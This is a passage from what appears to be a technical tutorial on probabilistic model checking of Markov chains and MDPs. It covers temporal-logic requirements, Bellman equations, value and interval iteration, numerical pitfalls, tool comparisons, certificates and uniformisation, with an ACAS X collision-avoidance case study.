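For CTMCs the corresponding notation is *continuous stochastic logic* (CSL). Its time bounds are real numbers, so `F<=1.5 "done"` refers to the field robot's first hour and a half, and `F[1,2] "done"` to the second hour. A cumulative cost such as `R{"energy"}=? [ C<=2 ]` is in watt-hours. The instantaneous form `I=2` uses the value assigned to the state without multiplying it by time, so with the same `"energy"` structure it gives the average power draw at two hours, in watts.

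CSL also has a steady-state operator, S, for the long-run probability of being in certain states. PRISM's *Property Specification* gives the example `S<0.01 [ num_sensors < min_sensors ]`, which means that the long-run probability of having too few working sensors is below 0.01. For the field robot, `S<=0.05 ["lost"]` is true. Every mission ends in done or lost, at rates of 0.96 and 0.04, so the long-run probability of lost is 0.04. If the robot instead went straight to a new job after each completed one, that probability would be 1, because every job carries the same risk and nobody retrieves a lost robot. The operator is most informative for systems that can recover from all their failures. PRISM supports it for Markov chains but not for MDPs.

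### Six requirements as formulas

The first three requirements in this table are for the corridor robot and the others are for the field robot. The label "stopped" covers both goal and crash. The structure "faults" adds 1 for each fault.

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| A mission ends in a crash with probability at most 5% | `P<=0.05 [ F "crash" ]` |
| The robot reaches the goal within three tries with probability at least 90% | `P>=0.9 [ F<=3 "goal" ]` |
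| It uses at most 5 units of energy on average before it stops | `R{"energy"}<=5 [ F "stopped" ]` |
| The robot finishes the job within three hours with probability at least 85% | `P>=0.85 [ F<=3 "done" ]` |
| It finishes without a single fault with probability at least 40% | `P>=0.4 [ "working" U "done" ]` |
| It has at most one fault on average in the first two hours | `R{"faults"}<=1 [ C<=2 ]` |

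The bound `F<=3` means three tries for one robot and three hours for the other. The bound matches the first wording only because each step of the corridor model is one try. If the modeller later adds a step for checking the battery, the formula will still be valid but will no longer express the requirement.

Two of the field robot's formulas are easy to check by hand. The first stint of work ends in completion with probability 0.48, so the fifth requirement holds. For the sixth, let f be the mean number of faults in a whole mission. Half of all stints end in a fault, after which the robot starts again, so f = 0.5(1 + f), which gives f = 1. The mean for the first two hours must be lower than this. Checking the three-hour deadline requires the numerical methods for continuous time.

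### Every policy or some policy

For an MDP, a bound can pose either the verification question (does every policy meet it?) or the synthesis question (does some policy?). Each comes down to one extreme value:

| Bound | Every policy meets it if | Some policy meets it if |
|---|---|---|
| at most p | the maximum is at most p | the minimum is at most p |
| at least p | the minimum is at least p | the maximum is at least p |

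By default, a bound on P or R in PRISM must hold for every policy. Applying the table to the corridor robot requires the highest and lowest values over all policies, including those that switch routes or choose at random. Forejt and colleagues state that some policy without memory or randomness always attains the maximum probability of ever reaching a target, and another attains the minimum. The corridor robot has only two such policies, so its crash probability ranges from 0.02 to 0.125. Some policy therefore meets "crash at most 0.05", but not every policy does. Every policy meets the 20% limit mentioned earlier.

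With a step limit, memory can help. The robot reaches the goal within three tries with probability 0.868 if it always chooses short and 0.858 if it always chooses long. Both are below the 90% in the table. One long try followed by short ones gives 0.91, so some policy meets the requirement. The worst policy, one short try followed by long ones, gives 0.847.

Reversing the inequality in a formula does not negate it. For the corridor robot, `P<=0.05 [ F "crash" ]` and `P>0.05 [ F "crash" ]` are both false, because each requires every policy to meet its bound. Negating the second formula means only that some policy keeps the crash probability at or below 0.05. Computing both extremes with `Pmin=?` and `Pmax=?` is usually clearer.

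When one policy must meet several requirements, it is not enough to check separately that each requirement can be met by some policy. Always choosing long satisfies the crash limit of 0.05, and always choosing short satisfies the energy limit of 5, but no policy satisfies both. PRISM's `multi(...)` form checks whether a single policy can meet all the limits.

### Infinite costs, cheap crashes and distant hazards

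The formula `R{"energy"}min=? [ F "goal" ]` gives the minimum expected energy the corridor robot needs to reach the goal. The result is infinity, because even the safest policy crashes with probability 0.02, a crashed robot never reaches the goal, and a run that never reaches the goal has infinite cost by definition. According to PRISM's list of frequently asked questions, the minimum expected cost is finite only if some policy reaches the target with probability 1, and the maximum is finite only if every policy does.

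The developers chose this rule because a run that never reaches its target usually keeps collecting cost, as when the cost is time. The rule fits the corridor robot badly because a wrecked robot uses no energy. PLASMA Lab's *Reward estimation for MDPs* describes a tool that instead counts the cost up to the last state of a run if the run misses its target. One tool can therefore return infinity and another a modest number for what looks like the same question.

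Totals without an end point can also be infinite. Sarwar (2024), in *Rewards & Properties Expressions*, a thread on PRISM's discussion forum, asked why the total number of lane changes in a model always came out as infinity. One of PRISM's developers replied that the formula, `Rmax=? [ C ]`, was fine. Such a total is finite only if the run ends up in states that add nothing more, so a car that can keep changing lanes forever has no finite maximum. Limiting the number of steps, or giving the road an end, would make the maximum finite.

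The usual remedy for the corridor robot is to stop counting energy at either the goal or the crash, as the earlier figures of 2.5 and 8 do. This rule rewards early failure. If the robot had a third action that used 1 unit and drove it straight into a wall, the minimum expected energy would fall to 1, and the policy that attained it would crash at once. Any such energy figure should come with the same policy's crash probability, or the search for a policy should include a limit on that probability.

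*Discounting* is another way to keep totals finite. A discount factor of 0.99 multiplies the cost at step i by 0.99ⁱ, so a cost of 1 at every step forever adds up to 100. PRISM supports discounting for accumulated rewards in DTMCs and MDPs, with the syntax `C{discount=0.99}`.

Discounting is poorly suited to safety. With a discount factor of 0.99, a hazard 200 steps away has a weight of 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.134, and for an agent that decides ten times a second, 200 steps are only 20 seconds. A policy that is certain to crash at step 200 therefore has a discounted crash cost of 0.134, while one that crashes immediately with probability 0.14 and is safe afterwards has a cost of 0.14, so the certain crash looks better. The P operator has no discount, which is a good reason to express hazards as probabilities even if the policy came from a method that discounts.

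### ACAS X: costs that decide when to warn a pilot

Large aircraft carry a system called TCAS that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its hand-written rules assume that pilots respond in a set way. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one pilot followed an air traffic controller instead of TCAS. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed a successor, ACAS X. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how the developers of ACAS X computed its advice from an MDP with costs instead of writing its rules by hand.

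von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, rebuilt an early published version of the model. Its states record the height difference, both climb rates, the last advisory and whether the pilot is following it. There are five cost terms:

- a cost for a near mid-air collision, meaning that the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically when their horizontal positions coincide;
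- a cost for starting an alert;
- a cost for strengthening an advisory;
- a cost for reversing it from climb to descend or the other way round;
- a reward for ending the alert with "clear of conflict".

The collision cost is large and the alert cost small. The computation works backwards from the moment when the horizontal positions coincide. If c(s, a) is the immediate cost of advisory a in state s, the expected total with t seconds left is

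T_t(s, a) = c(s, a) + E[min_a′ T_{t−1}(s′, a′)],

where T₀ is the collision cost or zero. The calculation covers only 40 seconds, so the totals are finite without a discount. The aircraft carries the finished table and looks up the cheapest advisory once a second.

In simulations by Kochenderfer and colleagues, ACAS X had a 47% lower collision risk than TCAS and gave 40% fewer alerts. But it gave 38% more advisories during approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, a situation the MDP did not explicitly represent.

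The table fixes every choice, which turns the MDP into a Markov chain that von Essen and Giannakopoulou checked with PCTL. Their probabilities are per encounter that starts on a near-collision course, not per flight. From the worst starting state, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 6.9 × 10⁻⁴. For pilots who always react immediately, the highest probability was 2.3 × 10⁻⁸, so almost all of the risk in the model came from slow or missing reactions.

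A second formula specified states in which the system stays silent although the probability of a near mid-air collision is above 0.1. Such states exist when the aircraft are at nearly the same height with only seconds left. The cost terms cause this silence, which a pilot could take for an all-clear. However, the chance of reaching such a state was at most 0.3% from any starting state.

The third check concerned split advisories, in which an alert stops and then starts again. In one run, the system issued a climb advisory for two seconds, stopped, and issued a descend advisory a second later. The cost for a reversal applies only when one advisory directly follows its opposite. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou suggest that changing direction after a short pause may therefore have incurred a lower cost. The cost terms could not easily penalise this pattern, but a temporal formula can describe it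 in one line.

They also recomputed the table on a finer grid of heights and climb rates with the same costs. The new table had a better expected total, but it gave fewer alerts and made near mid-air collisions noticeably more likely. Comparing only the totals would have made it look like an improvement. The grid used for checking also affected the results. For the original table, the average probability of a near mid-air collision was 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ on a medium grid and 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ on the finest. About 39 million simulated encounters without any grid gave an estimate near 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, so the coarser model overestimated the risk.

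The FAA has since completed the design, and other researchers have examined later versions. *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system* (Genin, Schmidt and colleagues, 2016) evaluated both safety and suitability for everyday operation. Other studies proved properties of the aircraft's motion instead of calculating probabilities. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) determined the relative positions and speeds for which the advice is safe. *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues) presents the method behind an independent safety evaluation of the final version, known as Run 15. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer) gives proofs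 that treat the encounter as a game. According to that paper, existing analyses of TCAS and ACAS X severely restricted how the other aircraft could manoeuvre, which limits what they guarantee in real encounters.

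## Computing probabilities and costs in a Markov decision process

Most analyses of an MDP compute the highest or lowest probability of reaching a set of target states, or the highest or lowest expected cost of reaching them. The software first finds the states whose probability is exactly 0 or 1, then sets up an equation for each remaining state, solves the equations and derives a policy from the solution. Solving the equations takes most of the time and is where most wrong answers arise.

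### Finding the certain cases

Whether a state's probability is exactly 0 or 1 depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. The software can therefore find these states by following arrows in the model's graph, which avoids rounding errors. Forejt and colleagues give the algorithms.

To find the states whose highest crash probability is 0, the software starts with the set {crash} and repeatedly adds every state that has an action that can lead into the set. When the set stops growing, the states outside it cannot reach a crash under any policy. For the corridor robot, the software adds start in the first step and never adds goal.

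For the lowest crash probability, a state joins the set only if every one of its actions could lead into the set. Each state left outside therefore has some policy that is certain to avoid a crash. Finding the states whose highest probability of reaching the target is 1 takes a nested search, because the policy must keep making progress towards the target without risking a move to a state from which no policy is certain to reach it.

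The same searches show which expected costs are infinite, since that depends only on whether policies reach the target with probability 1.

### The Bellman equations

Let x_s be the highest probability of reaching the target from state s. It is 1 in the target states and 0 in the states that the search has ruled out. Everywhere else,

x_s = maxₐ Σ_s′ δ(s, a)(s′) · x_s′.

In words, the value of a state is the value of its best action, and the value of an action is the average value of the states it may lead to. For the lowest probability, min replaces max. The lowest expected cost satisfies a similar equation,

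x_s = r_S(s) + minₐ ( r_A(s, a) + Σ_s′ δ(s, a)(s′) · x_s′ ),

with x_s = 0 in the target states. These are the *Bellman equations*. The corridor robot needs only one for each question, since its other two states are certain cases:

| Question | Equation | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest crash probability | x = max(0.1 + 0.2x, 0.01 + 0.5x) | 0.125 |
| Lowest crash probability | x = min(0.1 + 0.2x, 0.01 + 0.5x) | 0.02 |
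| Lowest expected energy until it stops | c = min(2 + 0.2c, 4 + 0.5c) | 2.5 |

These would be linear equations without the max or min, which requires the software to also find the action that gives the largest or smallest value in each state. Trying every combination of actions is impractical, because a model with 100 states and two actions in each has 2¹⁰⁰ memoryless policies.

### Three ways to solve them

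*Value iteration* starts with a value of 0 for every state outside the target and repeatedly recomputes each value from the right-hand side of its equation. For the policy that always chooses long, the equation is x = 0.01 + 0.5x, and the values are 0.01, 0.015, 0.0175, 0.01875 and so on, approaching 0.02. The nth value is the probability of a crash within n tries. It falls short of 0.02 by the probability of a later crash, which halves with every step in this example.

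If a formula has a step limit, the software does that many rounds and stops. For the highest probability of reaching the goal within three tries, the rounds give 0.7, 0.84 and then the 0.91 from the previous section. The rounds also give the policy, which takes the long route with three tries left, either route with two, and the short route with one.

Gauss-Seidel value iteration, a common variant, uses each new value immediately instead of waiting for the next round. Forejt and colleagues (2011) found that this reduced the number of rounds for a consensus protocol with 166,016 states from 70,681 to 35,403, and the time from 369 to 190 seconds. The speed of this variant also depends on the order in which it updates the states. *The Revised Practitioner’s Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) reports that value iteration took two to eight times as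 long with a random order as when it began with the states furthest from the start.

*Policy iteration* starts with any memoryless policy, solves the linear equations of the induced chain to find the policy's values, and switches to a better action wherever there is one. It repeats this until no switch helps. For example, suppose the aim is to minimise the crash probability and the first policy is to always choose short, which has the value 0.125. One long try followed by short ones would give 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.0725, so the policy switches to always choosing long, which has the value 0.02. One short try followed by long ones would give 0.104, so the computation ends. Policy iteration always ends because each switch improves the policy and there are only finitely many memoryless policies.

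*Linear programming* turns each action into an inequality. The highest crash probability is the smallest x for which

x ≥ 0.1 + 0.2x and x ≥ 0.01 + 0.5x.

These simplify to x ≥ 0.125 and x ≥ 0.02, so the answer is 0.125. The lowest crash probability is the largest x that satisfies the same inequalities with ≤, which is 0.02. In a model with many states, the program minimises or maximises the sum of all the values. Linear programs can also handle several objectives at once, which helps when trading cost against risk.

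Linear programming is the best of the three methods in theory, because its running time is polynomial in the size of the model, while value iteration and policy iteration can take exponential time. But most tools use value iteration because, as Kwiatkowska and colleagues explain, it copes better with large models.

### Temporal formulas

To check a formula such as `!"drive" U "checked"`, the software makes a small change to the model. In every state where "drive" is true and "checked" is not, it replaces the actions with one that stays in that state. It then computes the probability of reaching "checked". If one P is nested inside another, the software starts with the innermost formula and gives the states that satisfy it a new label.

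For an LTL formula, the software builds an *automaton*, a machine that reads a run step by step and records how much of the formula the run has fulfilled. It then forms the *product* of the automaton and the MDP, in which each state is a pair of an MDP state and an automaton state.

Suppose the corridor robot has to try the short route at least once, to inspect it, and also has to reach the goal. The automaton has two states, "not yet inspected" and "inspected", so the product contains two copies of the start state. After the inspection, the best policy takes the long route and succeeds with probability 0.98. Before the inspection, trying the short route succeeds with probability 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.896. Trying the long route gives at most half of that, because arriving without an inspection counts as a failure. The best policy therefore takes the short route first and the long route afterwards.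 This policy is memoryless in the product, but the actual robot has to store the automaton state to keep track of whether it has inspected the route.

A patrol formula such as `G F "a"` requires a run to visit states labelled "a" infinitely often, so reaching such a state once is not enough. An *end component* is a set of states, with some of their actions, in which a policy can stay forever and move from any state to any other. With probability 1, every run eventually settles in an end component, and where it settles determines whether it can fulfil the formula. The software finds the end components of the product that fulfil the formula, such as those containing a state labelled "a", and computes the highest probability of reaching one. To find the lowest probability of a formula, it computes the highest probability of the formula's negation and subtracts that from 1.

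The size of the automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but Forejt and colleagues note that formulas and their automata are usually much smaller than the model.

### When to stop

Value iteration approaches the answer without reaching it, so it needs a stopping rule. Usually, it stops when no value has changed by more than a set tolerance in the last round.

Suppose a robot crashes with probability 0.0005 at each step, reaches its goal with probability 0.0005, and otherwise stays where it is. Models with short time steps often have such small probabilities of leaving a state, because little happens in a tenth of a second. A crash and a success are equally likely, so the probability of eventually crashing is 0.5. Value iteration starts at 0, and its first step gives 0.0005. If the tolerance is 0.001, this change is small enough for the software to stop and report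 0.0005, which understates the risk of a crash by a factor of a thousand.

A smaller tolerance reduces the error but does not bound it. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the computation stops after about 6,200 steps with an error of 0.001, a thousand times the tolerance. Measuring the change relative to the current value does not bound the error either. With a relative tolerance of 0.001, the computation stops at a value near 0.25.

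Forejt and colleagues already warned that these rules don't guarantee how close the result is to the true answer. According to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023), nobody knew a reliable rule even for reachability until a few years earlier, and no tool offered a guarantee before then.

*Interval iteration* solves the problem by running value iteration twice, once from below starting at 0 and once from above starting at 1. In the example, after n steps the bounds are

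0.5 · (1 − 0.999ⁿ) and 0.5 · (1 + 0.999ⁿ).

The gap between the lower and upper bounds after n steps is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 0.001 when n reaches 6,905. The true value always lies between the bounds, so the software can stop then and report 0.5 with a known maximum error. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, but expected costs have no such natural limit, so the software must first compute a safe starting value for their upper bound.

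Optimistic value iteration gives the same kind of guarantee. It runs ordinary value iteration, guesses an upper bound slightly above the result and then checks the guess. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) introduced another method with this guarantee and showed, on a small example, how imprecise the standard algorithms of PRISM and Storm could be.

### A free wait action

Even bounds from both sides can fail to meet. Suppose the corridor robot gets a third action, "wait", which uses no energy and leaves it at the start. Waiting cannot cause a crash, so the highest crash probability is still 0.125. The equation becomes

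x = max(0.1 + 0.2x, 0.01 + 0.5x, x).

The lower bound still rises to 0.125. The upper bound is max(0.3, 0.51, 1) = 1 after the first step and after every later step, so interval iteration never ends. This happens because every number from 0.125 to 1 now solves the equation. The probability we want is the smallest solution, but the iteration from above stays at the largest.

The start state and its wait action form an end component. The usual fix is to *collapse* each end component into a single state that keeps only the actions leading out of it. Here this removes "wait", and the upper bound falls from 1 to 0.51, 0.265, 0.153, 0.131 and so on towards 0.125. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (2023) gives an example where the agent can move back and forth between two states. Both states have the same highest probability, because the agent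 can always go to whichever has the better way out, so merging them does not change that probability.

The lowest crash probability does change. It is now 0, because a robot that waits forever never crashes. The graph search finds this immediately. Without it, an iteration from above would converge to 0.02, the value for a robot that has to drive.

With energy, the error goes the other way. The equation for the lowest expected energy until the robot stops is now

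c = min(2 + 0.2c, 4 + 0.5c, c),

and value iteration from 0 gives min(2, 4, 0) = 0. The value doesn't change at all, so any stopping rule accepts it, and the software reports that the mission needs no energy. The right answer is still 2.5, because a robot that waits forever never stops, and by definition such a run has infinite cost. Every number from 0 to 2.5 solves the equation, and this time we want the largest.

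Collapsing works here too, as long as it applies only to end components in which every cost is zero. The values are then 2, 2.4, 2.48 and so on. The iteration can also start from a value known to be high enough, such as 8, the cost of always choosing "long". The values are then 3.6, 2.72, 2.544 and so on, approaching 2.5 from above. An engineer can also avoid the problem by giving "wait" a small cost. At 0.1 units per wait, the values rise from 0 by 0.1 a round until driving has a lower expected cost than waiting, and then approach 2.5.

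Extracting a policy needs similar care. The highest probability of reaching the goal is 0.98. At that value, a long try gives 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.98, and waiting also gives 0.98. Software that picks any action with the best value may therefore return a policy that always waits and never reaches the goal. Forejt and colleagues avoid this by recording the action during value iteration and replacing it only when another is strictly better. Waiting never improves on the current value, so this method never selects it.

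### Rounding errors

Computers normally store numbers with about 16 significant digits and round after every operation. This rounding rarely matters, but some small models are very sensitive to it and to the tolerances that solvers use.

Hartmanns and colleagues constructed a Markov decision process in which two chains of n states lead away from the start, one to success and the other to failure. At each state, the agent can try to move one step along the chain, with an even chance of returning to the start instead, or jump straight to the end, where success and failure are equally likely. The best policy succeeds with probability 2/3 and the worst with probability 1/3. For n = 20, which gives 41 states, ordinary value iteration in the model checkers Storm and mcsta returned 0.500 for the best policy and 0.247 for the worst.

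Policy iteration and linear programming are exact in theory, but their usual implementations also failed. Storm's policy iteration was correct up to n = 20. The commercial linear programming solver Gurobi was correct up to n = 18 with its default tolerance of 10⁻⁶, and up to n = 28 with the smallest tolerance it accepts, 10⁻⁹. Beyond those sizes, each gave about 0.5 for both the best and the worst policy. The advantage of moving rather than jumping roughly halves with each state closer to the start, so in a long enough chain it drops below any fixed tolerance.

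Policy iteration can also give a wrong answer when its solver for the induced chain is only approximate. Hartmanns and colleagues prove this with an example in which an agent can either accept a 10% chance of success or try another action. That action usually changes nothing but occasionally leads to a fair gamble, so an agent that keeps trying it succeeds half the time. Trying it once before accepting the 10% chance raises the probability of success only very slightly. A tiny solver error can hide this gain, and policy iteration then stops at 0.1 instead of 0.5.

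Exact fractions avoid all these errors but can grow very long, which slows the computation. Rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up at every operation is faster and keeps the true value between them, although the bounds may stop moving before they are close enough.

Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove a floating-point implementation of interval iteration correct, from the mathematics down to low-level code, and built it into mcsta. They report that it is about as fast as unverified tools. They argue against trusting proofs on paper because the published pseudocode of sound value iteration contains an omission that shows up on only one of 78 benchmark models, and because mcsta's earlier interval iteration for expected costs never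 finished on some inputs.

### How the tools compare

The research community has held several tool comparisons under the name QComp. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2019 edition compared nine tools on 100 basic problems, and that the 2020 edition used the same problems to examine how reliable the answers were. Neither edition ranked the tools. The 2023 edition covered harder subjects, such as stochastic games and partially observable MDPs, and did not include basic MDPs.

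Hartmanns and colleagues ran the most thorough recent comparison for basic MDPs. They tested Storm and mcsta on 80 problems, with a limit of 15 minutes, four processor cores and 16 GB of memory for each. For the 71 problems with reference values, they counted a result as wrong if it differed from the reference value by more than 0.1%.

| Method | Tool | Solved | Wrong | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
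| Value iteration, usual stopping rule | Storm | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| Value iteration, usual stopping rule | mcsta | 72 | 7 | 1 |
| Interval iteration | Storm | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Optimistic value iteration | Storm | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Value iteration with exact fractions | Storm | 25 | 0 | 55 |
| Policy iteration with exact fractions | Storm | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Linear programming with Gurobi | Storm | 47 | 1 | 32 |
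| Linear programming with exact fractions (SoPlex) | Storm | 10 | 0 | 70 |

Ordinary value iteration was the fastest method overall, but it gave wrong answers on 6% to 9% of the problems. In Storm, the two methods with guaranteed bounds solved more problems and made no errors, so there is little reason to use ordinary value iteration's stopping rule for safety work. Programming errors can still make the guaranteed methods give wrong results. In mcsta, interval iteration gave 12 and optimistic value iteration gave two, which Hartmanns and colleagues attribute at least partly to bugs in the code that collapses end components.

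Linear programming and policy iteration both perform better when the model is split into groups of states that can all reach one another and the groups are solved one at a time, beginning with those at the end. The table's figure for policy iteration includes this step. A short run of value iteration also helps both methods by supplying a good starting point. Even with these steps, linear programming was almost always slower than the alternatives.

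The ranking depends on the models. Hartmanns and colleagues also tested 200 models from a system that monitors the risk of letting a machine continue to operate. These models contain many transitions back to the start, like the chains described above. Ordinary value iteration gave wrong results for many of them, while policy iteration and linear programming did clearly better. They recommend optimistic value iteration as a default and suggest testing a few other configurations when a model takes too long. They also found that a 30% difference in speed between two methods on one computer can disappear on another.

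### Certificates that a separate program can check

A *certificate* is a set of easily checked numbers that prove a result, so users can verify the result without trusting the software that computed it. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, developed certificates for upper and lower bounds on probabilities and expected costs, and added them to Storm.

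Upper bounds are the easy case. Suppose a tool claims that the corridor robot, including its wait action, crashes with probability at most 0.126 under every policy. To check this, we put 0.126 into the expression for each action:

- short gives 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.126 = 0.1252
- long gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.126 = 0.073
- wait gives 0.126

None of the results exceeds 0.126, so a general theorem about fixed points guarantees that the true maximum doesn't either, regardless of how the tool found that number.

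To check the claim that some policy crashes with probability at least 0.124, a similar test requires an action whose result is at least the claimed value. The action short passes, with 0.1248, but a claim of 1 would also pass, because waiting gives 1. The certificate therefore includes, for each state, an upper limit on the number of steps to the target along some possible path that uses only actions that pass the test. Short passes the test for 0.124 and can lead to a crash in one step. If the claim is 1, only waiting passes, and it never leads to a crash, so no finite limit works and the checker rejects the claim.

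Interval iteration produces suitable values for a certificate as it runs, but ordinary rounding often makes them invalid by changing the last digits. Chatterjee and colleagues fixed this by rounding in the safe direction and mixing each new value with a little of the old one. Using either this method or exact policy iteration, they certified 396 of 447 benchmark problems. Producing certificates typically took up to twice as long as an ordinary run for exact policy iteration, and 1.5 to 4 times as long for interval iteration.

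Chatterjee and colleagues proved their checker correct in Isabelle/HOL, and it calculates with exact fractions. But it checks the finished list of states and transitions, and they have not verified the step that builds this list from a PRISM file. A mistake in that step would lead to a valid certificate for the wrong model.

*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends certification to combinations of temporal formulas. It also covers *witnesses*, parts of a model that are enough by themselves to establish the result and can show an engineer where it comes from.

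### How many states are feasible

The number of states is only a rough guide to how long a computation takes. In the 2011 timings, a wireless network model with 1.6 million states took 825 rounds of value iteration and about 2 seconds. The consensus protocol model had a tenth as many states but took over 150 times as long, because its values converged slowly.

Computing ordinary results for a model with a few million states usually takes seconds or minutes. The largest of the drone models described earlier, with 691 million states, took PRISM about four hours, which gives an idea of the upper range. Memory often becomes a limit before time does, because most of the methods in this section work on a complete list of transitions.

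Certified results are feasible only for smaller models. Chatterjee and colleagues usually produced a certificate within a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, but for models with more than 10 million, the computation mostly exceeded its 15-minute limit. Their verified checker needed a few seconds to check a certificate for 100,000 states and usually less than 30 seconds for a million. An engineer with a 50-million-state model can therefore expect to get a probability, but probably not a certificate for it.

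## Computing probabilities and costs in continuous time

Many questions about a continuous-time Markov chain involve no deadline, and the methods for discrete-time models work for them with little change. Questions with a deadline require another method, *uniformisation*, which replaces the chain with a discrete one that takes a random number of steps.

### Questions that need no clock

Dividing each rate by the total rate out of its state gives the *embedded chain*, a DTMC that records the order of events but not their timing. In the field robot's embedded chain, a stint of work ends in a fault with probability 0.5, completion with probability 0.48 and loss with probability 0.02, as given earlier. The probability x of ever being lost satisfies x = 0.02 + 0.5x, so x = 0.04. Multiplying every rate by ten would not change this result.

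Mean durations do depend on the rates, but they need no new method either. In lecture slides, Hermanns (2019) treats time as a cost on the embedded chain, where each visit to a state costs the mean stay there. With half an hour for a stint of work and a quarter of an hour for a recovery, the field robot's mean mission time m satisfies

m = 0.5 + 0.5(0.25 + m), which gives m = 1.25 hours.

The mean energy e follows in the same way from the 50 Wh for a stint, 5 Wh for a fault and 10 Wh for a recovery:

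e = 50 + 0.5(5 + 10 + e), which gives e = 115 Wh.

An average mission has two stints and one fault, so it uses 100 Wh for working, 10 Wh for recovering and 5 Wh for the fault itself. If recoveries took twice as long, recovering would use 20 Wh and the fault would still use 5 Wh. If faults were instead twice as frequent, recovering would use 20 Wh and the faults 10 Wh. The robot would still work for one hour in total, because it finishes or gets lost at a combined rate of 1 per hour of work, so the mean would be 130 Wh.

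### Uniformisation

The embedded chain cannot give the probability that the robot is lost within one hour, because it omits how long each step takes. That probability comes from solving the differential equation p′(t) = p(t)·Q, where p(t) lists the probability of each state at time t. The matrix Q contains the transition rates between states, and each diagonal entry is minus the total rate out of that state. The solution is p(0)·e^(Qt), but Katoen, in *Model Checking Meets Probability*, warns that computing this exponential directly as a power series is numerically unstable, mainly because Q mixes positive and negative numbers.

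Uniformisation avoids the problem by giving every state the same rate. The software chooses a rate q at least as high as the total rate out of any state. For the field robot this is 4 per hour, the rate of leaving recovery. Events now occur at rate 4 in every state, but in the working state, which the robot leaves at a rate of only 2, half of these events change nothing. The result is a DTMC with this step matrix:

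| From | Working | Recovering | Done | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| working | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| recovering | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| done | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| lost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The number of steps in t hours has a Poisson distribution with mean qt, whatever path the robot takes. If P is the step matrix, then

p(t) = Σᵢ e^(−qt) · (qt)ⁱ / i! · p(0)·Pⁱ.

Every entry of P lies between 0 and 1 and each row sums to 1, so the repeated multiplication is stable. For a deadline of one hour the Poisson mean is 4:

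| Steps in the hour | Probability of that many | Lost by then | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0183 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0733 | 0.0100 | 0.0007 |
| 2 | 0.1465 | 0.0150 | 0.0022 |
| 3 | 0.1954 | 0.0200 | 0.0039 |
| 4 | 0.1954 | 0.0238 | 0.0046 |
| 5 | 0.1563 | 0.0269 | 0.0042 |
| 6 | 0.1042 | 0.0294 | 0.0031 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.1104 | 0.0314 to 0.0370 | 0.0036 |

The products add up to 0.0223, the probability that the robot is lost within one hour. The same sum for completion gives 0.536.

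The series has infinitely many terms, so the software has to cut it off. The probability of more than 12 steps is 0.00027, so stopping after 12 can make any result too low by at most 0.00027, and never too high. The error for the lost state is smaller, about 0.00001, because the probability that the robot is lost never exceeds 0.04. Stopping after 17 steps instead brings the general bound below 10⁻⁶. Unlike the usual stopping rule of value iteration, this rule guarantees a bound on the error, apart from rounding.

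The field robot finishes within three hours with probability 0.868, which meets the earlier requirement of at least 85%.

### From the state at a deadline to a formula

Uniformisation gives the probability of being in a state *at* time t, whereas a formula such as `F<=1 "recovering"` holds if the robot enters the state at any time up to t = 1. Katoen solves this by making the target absorbing, which means removing its outgoing transitions so that a run that reaches it stays there. This changes nothing for done and lost, but it makes a large difference for recovering. The field robot is recovering at exactly one hour with probability 0.103, but the probability that it has had at least one fault by then is 0.432.

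For an "until" formula, the software also makes the states that break the condition absorbing. To find the probability of finishing within an hour without a fault, it makes the "recovering" state absorbing and computes the probability of reaching "done" within the hour, which is 0.415.

Intervals that start later than zero are easy to misread. The formula `F[1,2] "done"` is true if the robot is in the done state at some moment during the second hour, even if it finished after ten minutes. The formula's probability is therefore 0.763, whereas the probability of *finishing* during the second hour is 0.763 − 0.536 = 0.227.

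Some requirements combine several time limits. Katoen describes a robot that wanders over a grid and has to reach a certain cell within 10 time units without spending more than 2 at a stretch in any grey area. A *timed automaton*, which is an automaton with clocks, can express this requirement using one clock for the whole trip and another that restarts when the robot enters a grey area. Combining the automaton with the chain reduces checking the requirement to solving several ordinary deadline problems.

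### Costs up to a deadline

The expected cost up to time t needs the expected time in each state, which uniformisation also supplies. If πᵢ(s) is the probability of state s after i steps and N is the number of steps up to t, the expected time in s is

(1/q) · Σᵢ Pr(N > i) · πᵢ(s).

In its first hour the field robot works for 0.558 hours on average and recovers for 0.114 hours. Faults occur at a rate of 1 per hour of work, so their mean number is also 0.558. The expected energy use is 63.2 Wh, made up of 55.8 Wh for working, 4.6 Wh for recovering and 2.8 Wh for faults, each of which uses a one-off 5 Wh. Over two hours the mean number of faults is 0.794, which is within the earlier limit of one.

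### When rates differ widely

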